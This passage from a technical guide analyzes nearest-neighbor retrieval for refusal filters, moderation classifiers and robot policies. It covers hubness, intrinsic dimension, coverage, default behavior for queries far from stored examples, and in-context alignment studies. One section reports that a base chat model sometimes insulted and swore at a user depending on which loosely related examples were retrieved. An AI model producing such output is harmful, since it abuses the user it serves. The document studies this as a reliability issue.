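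A high count does not always mean something is wrong. Nielsen and colleagues also counted how often language models rank each word among the most likely next words. The hubs were common words such as "the" and "and". On one dataset, Pythia's predictions were right 39% of the time when it chose a hub and 28% of the time when it did not. Likewise, a plain balance question in a bank's store may have a high count because many customers ask it. The hubs between passages were different because they appeared next to passages with unrelated meanings.

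Rescaling the distances can reduce hubs. One family of methods divides the distance between two points by the typical neighbor distance around each, which penalizes points in dense regions. In tests by Salvy and colleagues, applying this repeatedly cut the top 1% from 8.8 times the average to 1.7 times, and the share of antihubs from 20% to almost nothing. A related correction in *MINER* lowered the share of images never retrieved from 1.6% to 0.4%, but the top image still appeared 182 times. These corrections improve the choice of neighbors but do not directly give a corrected distance for a new query, so a system that uses them should also keep the original distance for judging coverage.

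### Real data vary in fewer directions

Useful encoders do not scatter inputs at random. Beyer and colleagues identified two cases in which nearest neighbors remain meaningful in high dimensions. In the first, the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one, so that cluster is clearly closer than the others. In the second, the data have many coordinates but vary in only a few directions.

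*Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023) offers some evidence that distance can separate near from far in text. It indexed 210 million text sequences as vectors of 1,024 numbers and searched for the neighbors of 10,000 held-out sequences. The nearest neighbors were substantially closer than random pairs, and their distances kept falling as the index grew. However, the queries came from the same collection as the index, so the result may not hold for queries from elsewhere. The exception for clusters does not cover a query outside all of them, because its distances to the different clusters can be nearly equal.

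Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, defines a local version of the intrinsic dimension by how quickly the surrounding data thin out when the radius shrinks. Halving the radius around a point leaves half the data if they lie along a line, a quarter if they lie on a flat sheet, and 1/2ᵈ in d dimensions. Formally, the data around a query have local dimension d, up to a constant C ≥ 1, if

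share of data within s ≤ C · ε^(−d) · share of data within ε·s

for every radius s up to some r and every ε between 0 and 1.

This definition leads directly to the neighbor distance. Suppose a share p of the n stored examples lies within r of the query. Shrinking the radius to ε·r leaves a share of about p·εᵈ, if we ignore the constants. The radius reaches the k-th neighbor when that share equals k/n, so

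distance to the k-th neighbor ≈ r · (k/(n·p))^(1/d).

The length of the vectors does not appear. Kpotufe's theorem includes this distance and its constants in the error bound and shows that for a Lipschitz f the classical rate holds with the local dimension as d. The system does not need to know d. Kpotufe also gives a rule that comes close to this rate. It chooses k separately for each query by balancing 1/k against the squared distance to the k-th neighbor. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a similar result for data on a smooth curved surface, with an error guarantee that holds over the whole surface at once.

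Suppose a system retrieves the k = 16 nearest examples from a store of 40,000, of which 4,000 are spread evenly within distance 1 of the query. The 16th neighbor will be about 0.06 away in d = 2 dimensions, 0.33 if d = 5, 0.58 if d = 10 and 0.95 if d = 100. At d = 100, the nearest 16 examples are hardly closer than the other 3,984 within distance 1.

The theorem requires enough stored examples within distance r of the query. In an empty region, only a large r meets that requirement, and the bias limit grows with r regardless of dimension. For the bank's ransom note, r is at least 10, so a low intrinsic dimension does not keep the bias limit small.

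By one measure in Parupudi, all-MiniLM-L6 uses about 37% of its 384 dimensions, or roughly 140. That figure describes the whole dataset and can be misleading, because neighbor distance depends on the local dimension, which can be much lower and can differ between parts of the store. A curve that winds through a room, for example, extends in three directions overall but only one at any point.

### How many examples cover a region

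Dimension also determines how large a store must be to leave no gaps. Suppose the possible inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the operator wants every query to be within 0.1 of a stored example in each coordinate. Each example covers a length of 0.2 along each axis, so the store needs five positions per axis and 5ᵈ examples in all.

| Dimension d | Examples needed, 5ᵈ |
|---|---|
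| 2 | 25 |
| 6 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion |

A store of 40,000 cases, the size of CaseLaw's, could cover six dimensions this way but not seven, and only if the cases formed a perfect grid. A store built from real traffic has near duplicates in some places and gaps in others. The standard also loosens as d grows, since an example within 0.1 in each of ten coordinates can be 0.32 away in a straight line.

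Retrieval works with stores of ordinary size because real inputs rarely fill a cube. The count matters when someone proposes to cover every conceivable query. Unless the encoder confines queries to very few dimensions, the store can cover only the regions where queries are expected.

### When concentration makes a shifted query easier to spot

Concentration makes it hard to tell which of many unrelated examples is nearest to a query, but it can make it easy to tell that the query doesn't belong with any of them. In the Gaussian model, a point's distance from the center is about √m, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 regardless of the dimension, so ordinary points lie in a thin shell.

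Shifting a query by 0.5 in every coordinate raises its squared distance from the center from about m to about 1.25·m. With 10 coordinates, this moves the query outward by about half a standard deviation, which is too little to notice. With 384 coordinates it moves by 3.3 standard deviations, and with 2,560 by more than 8. Distances to the stored examples shift similarly, so the neighbor distance can be used to detect such a query even when the order of its neighbors is arbitrary. Detectors based on typicality, which flag inputs outside the usual band, rely on the same effect.

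The advantage depends on the shift being spread over many coordinates. If the total length of the shift is fixed at 5, a query with 384 coordinates moves only 0.9 standard deviations farther from the center, and one with 2,560 moves about 0.35. A query can also move along the shell into an empty region without changing its distance from the center. Neighbor distance may still detect that move if the stored examples are clustered enough that the empty region is noticeably farther from them.

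### The convex hull is a poor test of coverage

Coverage can also be defined by whether the query lies between stored examples, inside their convex hull. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the stored points, and each point in it is a weighted average of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines a prediction inside the hull as interpolation and one outside it as extrapolation.

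*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues from theory and experiments that in datasets with more than 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing points. The Gaussian model shows why. A query with 384 coordinates lies about 19.6 from the center. Along the query's direction, the stored points have a standard deviation of only 1, and the farthest of 10,000 reaches about 3.9. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest input, so no weighted average of the stored points reaches the query. The store would need more than 10⁸⁰ examples before even one was likely to extend that far.

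The query in this calculation came from the same distribution as the store, so a hull test would reject nearly all ordinary traffic along with the shifted queries. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out a simpler reason the test fails for small stores. A store of 100 examples, like kNNGuard's, spans at most 99 dimensions, so almost every new point falls outside the hull if the vectors have more dimensions than that. Even with only 64 features per image, *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification still requires significant extrapolation, though by a limited amount. A query's distance from the hull may therefore be more informative than whether it falls outside.

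The hull can also be a poor guide to coverage in two dimensions, where it encloses a lot of space. In the bank's store, the point (4, 1.5) is inside the hull, but its three nearest examples, two labeled "allow" and one labeled "refuse", are 2.1 units away. The point (6, 0.9) is just outside the hull but only 0.1 units from "What is my account balance?" The second query is much better covered when measured by neighbor distance.

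### Checks to run

An operator can find out which of these effects are present using the store, the encoder and a sample of recent queries that are not in the store. The first and simplest check is a histogram that compares the distance from each query to its nearest stored example with the distances between random pairs of inputs. If the two groups overlap heavily, the distance to the nearest example is a poor measure of coverage. Beyer and colleagues recommend the same comparison and warn that a nearest neighbor may not be useful when its distance is close to the average. For a single query, the ratio of the nearest distance to the median distance is a quick check. In the bank's store, this ratio is 0.14 for the balance query and 0.66 for the ransom note.

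Neighbor distances also give an estimate of the local dimension. If the k₁-th neighbor is at distance r₁ and the k₂-th at r₂, rearranging the formula for the neighbor distance gives

d ≈ ln(k₂/k₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

A query whose 10th neighbor is at 0.30 and whose 40th is at 0.40 has an estimated dimension of 4.8. If the 40th were at 0.31, the estimate would be 42. Single estimates are noisy, so it is better to take the median over many queries and repeat the calculation with other values of k. A low estimate doesn't guarantee that distance separates near from far. Beyer and colleagues describe points at the corners of a high-dimensional cube, which have a fractal dimension of zero but are among the worst cases for nearest-neighbor search.

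Counting hubs requires a fairly large sample of queries, because a small one leaves many examples unretrieved by chance. A reasonable aim is an average of at least 10 retrievals per example, which takes 25,000 queries for a store of 40,000 examples with k = 16. The operator can list the most retrieved examples, read them alongside some of the queries that retrieved them, and correct any wrong labels. The share of examples that were never retrieved shows how much of the store the current traffic doesn't use, though some may be there for rare queries that the sample missed.

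To test stability, the operator rewords each query several times without changing its meaning and repeats the search. The overlap between two result lists is the number of examples they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of ten with eight in common have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. Recording whether the decision changes also helps, since swapping one "allow" example for another does no harm, as does reporting queries with near and distant neighbors separately. Low overlap suggests that the search is unreliable, but high overlap does not prove that the neighbors are relevant, because a hub can be the nearest example to every paraphrase.

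## Work out what the system does when no example is near

When every stored example is far from the query, the retrieved labels give little information about the right answer, but the system still returns an answer. The formula that combines the labels determines that answer. Designers usually choose the formula for its accuracy on ordinary queries, so its behavior far from the stored examples is often unintended. An operator can work out this behavior in advance by calculating what the formula returns as the query moves farther from the examples.

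### A local average can only mix stored answers

The weights in a local average are never negative and add up to 1, so the score can't fall below the smallest retrieved label or rise above the largest. If every retrieved label is "allow" (0), the score is 0 whatever the query is. A robot that blends stored movements has the same limit. If one demonstration passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, a robot that follows an equal blend of the two may hit the obstacle. If the right response to a question about a dead customer's account is to ask for a death certificate, no mixture of "allow" and "refuse" will produce that response.

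Dividing by the total weight causes a separate problem. As the bank's filter showed, the division preserves only the relative distances. In the Nadaraya-Watson estimate, the sum of the kernel values measures how much evidence the store holds near the query, and dividing by it removes that information from the score.

Two examples are enough to show how badly this can go. Put an "allow" example at 0 and a "refuse" example at 1 on a line, and use a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 0.5. An example at distance d then has a kernel value of exp(−2d²), and the refusal score at position x simplifies to

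score(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(2−4x)).

| Query position | Refusal score | Kernel value of the nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 1.0000000000000000 | e^(−162), or about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹ |

The score is 0.88 at the "refuse" example and 0.98 half a unit beyond it. At position 10 it equals 1 to sixteen decimals, although there is almost no evidence there. Anyone who reads the score as confidence will therefore trust the system most where it has the least evidence.

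### How the common rules behave far away

The k-nearest-neighbor rule returns an answer however far the query is from the stored examples. As a query moves away in a fixed direction, its neighbors eventually become the k examples that lie farthest in that direction, and the vote stays constant from then on. With k = 1, the answer to any distant query comes from one of the outermost examples, never from one in the middle of the store. Inverse-distance weights change little, because the ratio between the query's distances to any two neighbors approaches 1, so the weighted vote approaches an unweighted one.

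A Gaussian kernel goes to the opposite extreme and gives nearly all the weight to one example. The nearest example outweighs the second-nearest by a factor of

exp[(d₂² − d₁²) / (2h²)].

As the query moves away, the difference between its squared distances to two examples grows in proportion to the distance traveled, unless both examples lie equally far in that direction. For the bank's ransom note, the squared distance is 100 to the nearest request, "How do I order a new card?", and 164 to the next nearest. With a bandwidth of 1, the nearest request gets about 80 trillion times the weight of the next, so it alone effectively determines the output. The kernel values add up to about 2 × 10⁻²² for the ransom note, compared with 1.8 for the balance query.

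With cosine distance, the weights can become nearly equal instead, because this distance never exceeds 2. In the earlier case of 10,000 unrelated examples with 384 random coordinates, the best cosine is about 0.20 and the average is 0. Inverse-distance weighting gives the best example a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and an average one a weight of 1, whereas a near copy with a cosine of 0.99 would get 100. The score for an unrelated query is therefore close to the share of "refuse" labels among the examples used. If the system uses the whole store and 30% of the labels are "refuse", every such query scores about 0.3. A very narrow kernel keeps the weights unequal, but then the answer depends on accidental differences between unrelated examples. With a weight of exp(cosine/0.01), for instance, the best example gets e²⁰ times the weight of an average one.

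Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector. In the bank's store, the card question at (8, 4) and the forbidden question about splitting a deposit at (2, 1) lie in the same direction from the origin, so they have the same cosine similarity to every query. By this measure, the three requests nearest the ransom note are these two and the attempt to sign in as an ex-husband. The vote is now two to one for refusal. Refusing is correct, but the system does so only because of where three unrelated requests happen to lie.

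If a kernel has limited reach and no stored example lies within that reach, the estimate is 0/0 and the designer has to supply a default. Trottner multiplies the estimate by an indicator that is 1 if at least one stored example lies within the bandwidth and 0 otherwise, so an uncovered query always scores 0. The squared error for such a query is f(q)², where f(q) is the right score. This error is 0 if the right answer is "allow" and 1, the largest possible, if it is "refuse". If the labels were reversed, with 1 for "allow", the same default would be a refusal.

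Zero is a reasonable default in Trottner's theory because uncovered queries become rare as the store grows. If a share p of incoming examples is close enough to the query to be used, and the examples are independent, the chance that none of n stored examples is close enough is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a topic that makes up one in ten thousand conversations, that chance is 37% with 10,000 stored conversations and about 0.005% with 100,000. Trottner proves a similar exponential bound for examples that arrive in sequence and depend on one another. But if the process that fills the store never produces relevant examples, p is 0 and the query gets the default however large the store grows.

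Rounding can produce 0/0 even with a Gaussian kernel, whose values are mathematically never zero. Single-precision arithmetic, which many encoders use, has no positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵. At position 10 in the two-example store, both kernel values round to zero and the division returns "not a number". Any comparison with this value counts as false, so a program that refuses when the score is at least 0.5 will allow the request, but one that allows it when the score is below 0.5 will refuse. Many libraries avoid the problem by rescaling the kernel values before the division, which restores the score of 1. The far default can therefore depend on a programming detail that doesn't affect ordinary queries.

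### Estimates that return to a prior mean

Gaussian-process regression avoids false certainty by starting from a default. It treats the right score as an unknown function with a prior mean m(x), the score expected at x before anyone has seen a label. A kernel k(x, x′) describes how closely the scores at two inputs are related. *Posterior Consistency for Gaussian Process Approximations of Bayesian Posterior Distributions* (2016) gives the estimate for labels without noise, which amounts to

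score(q) = m(q) + a₁·[y₁ − m(x₁)] + … + aₙ·[yₙ − m(xₙ)].

The method computes the coefficients a₁ to aₙ by multiplying the kernel values between the query and the examples by the inverse of the matrix of kernel values among the examples. If the labels are noisy, it first adds the noise variance to the diagonal of that matrix. Unlike the weights of a local average, the coefficients don't have to add up to 1. With the usual kernels, they all shrink to zero as the query moves away from the examples, which leaves only the prior mean. Kernel ridge regression gives the same estimate as this method does with a prior mean of zero, so its default far from the examples is 0 unless someone adds an offset.

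With a prior mean of 0.5 and the same Gaussian kernel, the two-example store gives a refusal score of 0.84 at position 1.5 and 0.50 at position 3 and beyond. The method also calculates a variance, which measures how much uncertainty remains. The variance is zero at the "refuse" example, 63% of its prior value at position 1.5, and almost 100% at position 3.

The prior mean can be a poor default too. In *Gaussian Process with dissolution spline kernel* (2024), a model with a prior mean of zero estimated how much of a drug had dissolved over time. Without the measurements at time points 30 and 40, its curve moved toward zero in the gap and no longer rose steadily, although the amount of dissolved drug should not fall. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), a review, advises choosing the prior mean and the kernel to reflect what one already knows about the function.

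Ambrogioni (2023), in *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes*, objects to having estimates return to an average. If a student had very high grades in primary school, it is safer to expect good grades in college than average ones. Ambrogioni designed kernels that keep the estimate close to the nearest known value. Applied to the two-example store, the simplest kernel gives a refusal score of 1 at position 10, as the nearest-neighbor rule does. But the variance grows by 2 for every unit of distance beyond the last example, so it still shows that the estimate is uncertain. In a stock-price forecasting test, the new kernels had losses between 4 and 10, while the usual ones had losses of about 75 (lower is better).

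This approach suits stock prices because tomorrow's price is usually close to today's. Requests to a bank don't form a series like this, and the stored request nearest to the ransom note may have nothing to do with it. A filter that returns to a chosen default is easier to defend.

### A robot that replayed its training

A trained network can have the same kind of default behavior far from its training examples, even without an explicit store of them. A diffusion policy controls a robot by turning random numbers into a movement sequence, removing noise step by step with guidance from camera images. He and colleagues trained one to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position. They spread the positions evenly over the workspace but left out a square in the middle.

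They then tested the policy with the cup between the training positions, in the empty square and outside the fixed camera's view. In other tests, they left the cup at a training position but added objects such as a hammer, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog. Every time, the policy almost exactly repeated one of its training sequences. A policy that had learned how grasping depends on the cup's position should have blended neighboring demonstrations when the cup stood between them, and it might have moved erratically when shown the cat.

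To measure this, He and colleagues defined a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (distance from the robot's movement to the closest demonstration) / (distance from the closest demonstration to the second-closest).

Exactly repeating a demonstration scores 1, a path halfway between the two demonstrations scores 0.5, and a movement 2 mm from the closest demonstration scores 0.9 if the next demonstration is 20 mm from the closest one. The policy scored close to 1 both with and without the distractions. When the images were unfamiliar, nearly all the strong matches were with a single demonstration, and the policy seemed to fall back on one or two fixed sequences. In later simulated tests with 196 demonstrations per task, He and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.88 for moving a can and 0.82 for placing a ring on a peg.

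The score measures repetition, not whether the movement was appropriate. In five of seven altered scenes with the cup at a training position, the policy repeated the correct demonstration, and in the other two it repeated a wrong one. The wrist camera may have helped, since the animal pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view.

He and colleagues then built the explicit version mentioned earlier, the Action Lookup Table, which finds the stored moment with the highest cosine similarity to the current one and replays its movement. They trained its encoder to place two altered copies of the same moment close together and different moments far apart. On familiar scenes, the lookup table and the diffusion policy both completed every trial, but the lookup table took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with 2.65 for the diffusion policy. The lookup table also switches the robot to a safe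 fallback behavior if the highest cosine similarity is below a cutoff. The results table lists the seven altered scenes by number.

| Encoder input | Cutoff | Flagged as unfamiliar | Passed, with the correct demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and arm position | 0.9 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 7 |
| Images only | 0.9 | All seven | None |
| Images only | 0.75 | 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

With images only, lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.75 let through five scenes, and the lookup was right in all five, including the two where the diffusion policy had failed. The higher cutoff would have stopped the robot unnecessarily in those scenes. Adding the arm's position let scene 7 through even at 0.9, possibly because a familiar arm position raised the similarity despite the unfamiliar image. The retrieved movement was correct, but a familiar component could also hide a change that matters.

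Seven scenes and 30 demonstrations are too few to establish either cutoff for another robot. He and colleagues say the lookup table will probably not scale well to large datasets. They also had to carefully tune the cutoff, the training length and a setting of the training loss.

Other trained policies behave differently far from their data. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a 2026 version of the study by He and colleagues, compares the diffusion policy with two other kinds of network. ACT blended demonstrations but coped poorly with unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, which had much more prior training, handled unfamiliar scenes well, with a mixture of blending and repeating demonstrations.

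Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) found in *Beyond Validation Loss* that diffusion policies trained on larger sets also drift toward their own examples. They trained two policies on separate sets of 200 simulated demonstrations and gave both the same new situations. The policies' actions first became more alike, but diverged late in training as each policy moved closer to its own demonstrations. The loss on new data rose most in situations with few similar training examples. These results cast doubt on He and colleagues' view that memorization is beneficial. In a test on a real robot, a policy saved after 46 passes through the training data outperformed the one saved after 200 by 10%.

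*Much Ado About Noising* (2025) instead attributes the success of such policies to outputs that stay close to the set of plausible actions, and finds that matching the exact distribution of the demonstrations matters less. Under either explanation, an unfamiliar image can produce a smooth, competent-looking movement that is wrong for the scene, so an observer can't rely on the quality of the movement to spot the error.

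### Choose the far default on purpose

Every combining rule has a default behavior for queries far from all stored examples, whether or not the designer chose it deliberately. This table uses the bank's ransom note to show how much that behavior depends on the rule, keeping the store and the query the same in every row.

| Rule | Refusal score for the ransom note |
|---|---|
| Equal votes, 3 nearest by straight-line distance | 0 |
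| Equal votes, 3 nearest by cosine | 0.67 |
| Inverse-distance weights on all six requests | 0.41 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0 |
| Kernel that stops at distance 3 | 0/0 |
| Gaussian process, Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1, prior mean 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Kernel ridge regression, same kernel, no offset | 0 |

A small change gives any kernel estimate a default of the designer's choosing. Writing Kᵢ for K(dᵢ/h), it adds an imaginary example with label c and a fixed weight λ:

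score(q) = (λ·c + K₁y₁ + … + Kₙyₙ) / (λ + K₁ + … + Kₙ).

The real examples outweigh λ near the store, but their kernel values vanish far from it, so the score approaches c. With λ = 0.1, c = 0.5 and a bandwidth of 1, the bank's balance query still gets a refusal score of 0.03, while the ransom note gets 0.50. In the two-example store, where the bandwidth is 0.5, the score at position 10 falls from 1 to 0.50.

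*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) does something similar for a network that estimates its own uncertainty. The method measures how far an input is from a set of points that represent the training data, and moves the estimated variance toward a value chosen in advance as this distance grows. The same approach works for a score from a vote, which has no total weight to compare with λ.

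The choice of c depends on how the system uses the score. Setting c to 0.5 limits the worst possible error, but a filter with a cutoff at 0.5 will still refuse or permit the query, depending on how the programmer wrote the comparison. It is safer to return a separate "uncovered" result along with the score and handle it explicitly, as CaseLaw does when no stored case qualifies to vote. If the examples go into a language model's prompt, the default also depends on what the model would do without them.

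An output of zero isn't always safe for a robot. It stops the arm if the stored actions are velocities, but if they are joint positions, it moves the arm to its zero position, possibly through an obstacle.

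## Examine retrieved examples that go into a language model's prompt

A label vote depends only on the retrieved labels. When a language model reads the same examples in its prompt, its training also affects its answer, so it might refuse to translate the bank's ransom note even if all three retrieved requests are labeled "allow". For a query far from the stored examples, the result depends on whether the retrieved examples or the training has more influence. No formula predicts which it will be for a full-sized language model, but theorems about much smaller models explain how examples can affect an answer, and experiments with chat models and moderation systems show how strong each influence can be.

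### Attention as a local average

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. One explanation is that the model computes something like a Nadaraya-Watson estimate. This explanation is based on attention, which combines information from different parts of the input. An attention head compares the current position with the others, turns each comparison into a positive weight and returns a weighted average.

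Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, analyzed a single head that receives n labeled examples and a query. In the simplest case, every input is a vector of length 1 and the head computes

score(q) = [exp(w·s₁)·y₁ + … + exp(w·sₙ)·yₙ] / [exp(w·s₁) + … + exp(w·sₙ)].

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the query and the i-th example, and w is a number the head learns during training. For vectors of length 1, sᵢ equals 1 − dᵢ²/2, where dᵢ is the straight-line distance between them. Substituting this gives every weight the same factor e^w, which cancels in the division and leaves weights proportional to exp(−w·dᵢ²/2). This is the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1/√w.

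Pretraining (the training a model gets before anyone uses it) therefore sets the bandwidth. Collins and colleagues prove that the best w increases with n·L²/σ², where L is the steepness of the training tasks and σ² is their label noise. For functions made of two straight slopes that meet at a bend, w grows at a rate between the 1/(d+2) and 2/(d+2) powers of that quantity, where d is the number of coordinates in each input. Steeper tasks narrow the bandwidth and noisier labels widen it, the same trade-off between bias and noise as in choosing k.

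The head's bandwidth stays the same when the task changes. In one experiment by Collins and colleagues, a head trained on straight-line functions did well on cosine waves of the same steepness. Heads trained on cosine waves ten times as steep, or a tenth as steep, did much worse. If large models behave similarly, an operator who writes sharp rules into a prompt can't adjust the bandwidth and has to rely on one that suited the pretraining tasks.

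Under this formula, the weights never reach zero, even far from the examples, because vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Suppose w = 5 and the prompt contains four examples. If one is identical to the query and the others are at right angles to it, the identical one gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98% of the weight. If all four are at right angles to the query, each gets 25%, and the output is the plain average of four unrelated labels.

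Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, extended the theory to data on a manifold, a smooth curved surface in a higher-dimensional space. They prove that a five-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, can compute the Gaussian estimate exactly. They also bound the error of a transformer trained on many tasks. As the number of examples n in the prompt grows, the error falls at the classical rate for the surface's intrinsic dimension, apart from logarithmic factors, provided there are very many training tasks. The bound has a second term that grows with n and shrinks only with the square root of the number of training tasks. The theorem also assumes that the query and the examples come from the same uniform distribution over the surface, so it gives no guarantee for a query in a region without examples.

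### How well real models fit

These theorems describe small networks that predict numbers. To see whether a real language model behaves this way, Han, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (2023). (This is not the Han who wrote *In-Context Alignment*.) They gave GPT-J movie reviews with sentiment labels and asked it to label another review. For each of its 448 attention heads, they averaged the example labels, weighting each label by how much attention its example received.

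With the best head, this average matched the model's own answer 89.2% of the time. On five other tasks, the best head for each matched 63% to 84% of the answers. The attention weights contain enough information to predict most answers, but this doesn't prove that the model relies on these heads. Choosing the best of 448 heads also biases the results in the theory's favor.

In the same study, Han and colleagues also computed a kernel estimate with review similarities from the encoder all-MiniLM-L6. It labeled 50% of the reviews correctly, about as well as guessing, while weights from the best attention head reached 79%. The heads that best reproduced the model's answers tended to give more weight to examples for which the model would predict similar next words. A retrieval encoder may therefore choose examples that the language model does not treat as similar to the query, since neighbor distance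 reflects only the encoder's measure of similarity.

Shen and colleagues compared attention to a Gaussian kernel in a small transformer they trained on functions over a sphere. The average correlation between the two was 0.86 with four examples in the prompt and 0.67 with 32. Their evidence from a real language model is much weaker. They sorted GPT-2's attention scores for five sentences from highest to lowest and found that the curves resembled a kernel, but any scores sorted this way produce a falling curve.

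Han and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel account does not explain two facts. Changing the order of the examples can change a model's answer, although a weighted average does not depend on order. Models can also answer well even when the example labels are random. Han and colleagues attribute this to other reasoning that the model performs on the text.

In the simplified head, the weights of the examples add up to 1. A real model spreads its attention over the whole prompt, including the instructions and the query itself, so the examples can receive a small share. For distant queries, the model could then behave like the previous section's kernel estimate with an imaginary example, where the default c is the model's own judgment. Irrelevant examples would lose their weight, and the model would answer as if they were absent. The Class-RAG experiments below suggest that this is too optimistic.

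A designer can also make the kernel explicit. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of a model for tabular data with a kernel estimate. It performed about as well as existing models on 55 datasets, and users can see how much each example contributed to a prediction. The weights still add up to 1, so this system also needs a separate check for distant queries.

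### When the examples are unfamiliar too

A prompt-based system can fail even when the store contains a perfect match. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in a one-layer model. They trained it on prompts whose inputs came from K orthogonal directions. Each task gave every direction a random value, and the model had to find the examples that matched the query and copy their label.

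They then considered prompts whose examples and query both came from new directions. The trained comparison responds only to the directions seen in training. If the new directions are at right angles to all of those, every comparison comes out as zero, every example gets the weight e⁰ = 1, and the model gives equal attention to every direction. The prompt contains exact copies of the query with the correct label, but the model cannot pick them out. For K = 4, their formula gives an average squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for a model that always answers zero.

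The failure can also occur without new dimensions, because attention is again uniform if the query points in the average direction of the training inputs. Small shifts do little harm, according to the same theorem.

Deng and colleagues also trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only text from fiction. On government documents, telephone conversations and articles from the magazine Slate, its error tended to rise as the text became less similar to the fiction. On travel writing, the error stayed within a narrow range. On a more distant dataset, it fell, rose and fell again as similarity decreased. Distance from the training data therefore predicts the error only roughly.

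*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that a small transformer learned to decode English text in which each letter had been swapped for another. On random strings of letters, it still came close to the accuracy of known attacks, although it needed more examples. The random strings used the same alphabet as the training text, which may be why this model did not fail as the one-layer model does on entirely new directions.

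Operators therefore can't rely on a small neighbor distance alone, because the language model may handle that kind of input poorly. The system could retrieve a near copy of a new request from its example bank and still give a bad answer if both are in a language the model has barely learned.

### Retrieved and fixed examples in chat models

*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) is an early test of how far examples alone can shape a chat model's behavior. Han used a store of 9,716 prompts, each with a response from GPT-3.5, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each query, the system retrieved similar prompts and their responses until they filled about 3,000 tokens, which took 9.4 examples on average. GPT-4 then compared Llama 2's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

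| Examples in the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| Random examples from the store | 62.9% |
| Retrieved examples | 78.4% |

Random examples account for 51.5 of the 67 points gained, so most of the improvement came from showing the model how an assistant answers. Choosing examples similar to the query added only 15.5 points. The results with random examples roughly indicate what happens to a query far from every stored example, because its nearest examples may be almost as unrelated. The model can still write a fluent and useful answer to such a query, so fluency doesn't show that the store covers it.

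One of Han's test prompts asked for a poem about the first ten chemical elements. The top retrieved prompts were about poems or about elements, never both, but the model still wrote a rhyming poem about the elements. A local average could not have combined the examples this way.

The other prompt asked the model to insult the user and swear. The first two retrieved prompts asked for a dirty joke and for instructions to curse someone, and both were stored with refusals. The next three were harmless and had ordinary answers. The model sometimes refused and sometimes insulted the user, and a 70-billion-parameter version did the same. Han suspects that the mixture of refusals and ordinary answers caused this. If so, the behavior on a sensitive request depended on which loosely related prompts were retrieved, and on chance.

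With a fixed set of examples, the prompt no longer depends on finding stored examples near the query. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) puts the same three examples and the same written instructions before every query. This takes less compute than retrieval because the model can process the fixed text once and reuse the result. The designer also decides in advance what guidance an unusual query will receive.

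In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of such a fixed prompt matter. They used untuned Llama 2 models of three sizes, and GPT-4o graded the answers on a scale up to 5. The examples mattered most. The smallest model scored at least 4.19 whenever it had the examples, while the largest scored at most 3.81 without them. The written instructions affected the average score less, but they could be important for safety. Adding them to the examples raised the smallest model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00.

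With the full prompt, the largest model did better than Meta's tuned chat version of the same size, but the two smaller models did worse than their tuned versions. Huang and colleagues also found that this method lagged behind tuned models in multi-turn conversations and in following detailed instructions. Huang's and Han's tests used different queries and scores, so the results do not show whether fixed examples work better than retrieved ones.

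### Class-RAG with the wrong store and the right one

The clearest evidence on what happens when a store lacks relevant examples comes from Class-RAG, Meta's moderation classifier. For each query, it retrieves the two nearest examples labeled "safe" and the two nearest labeled "unsafe". A vote among these four would always tie, so vote agreement is uninformative. The prompt includes the examples with written explanations, but not their distances from the query. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Chen and colleagues tuned for this task then judges the query. The score is the probability the model gives to the word "unsafe".

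In one prompt from the paper's appendix, the retrieved examples match the query poorly. The query is a caption about a clock tower behind a building, with stray spaces inside the words. The two "unsafe" examples describe old men, and the two "safe" ones describe a dancer at a festival and a giggling child. One of the "unsafe" examples has what looks like an error message where its explanation should be.

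Chen and colleagues built the original store of 7,050 examples from CoPro, the same collection of prompts they used to tune the model. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all possible cutoffs and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the system flags.

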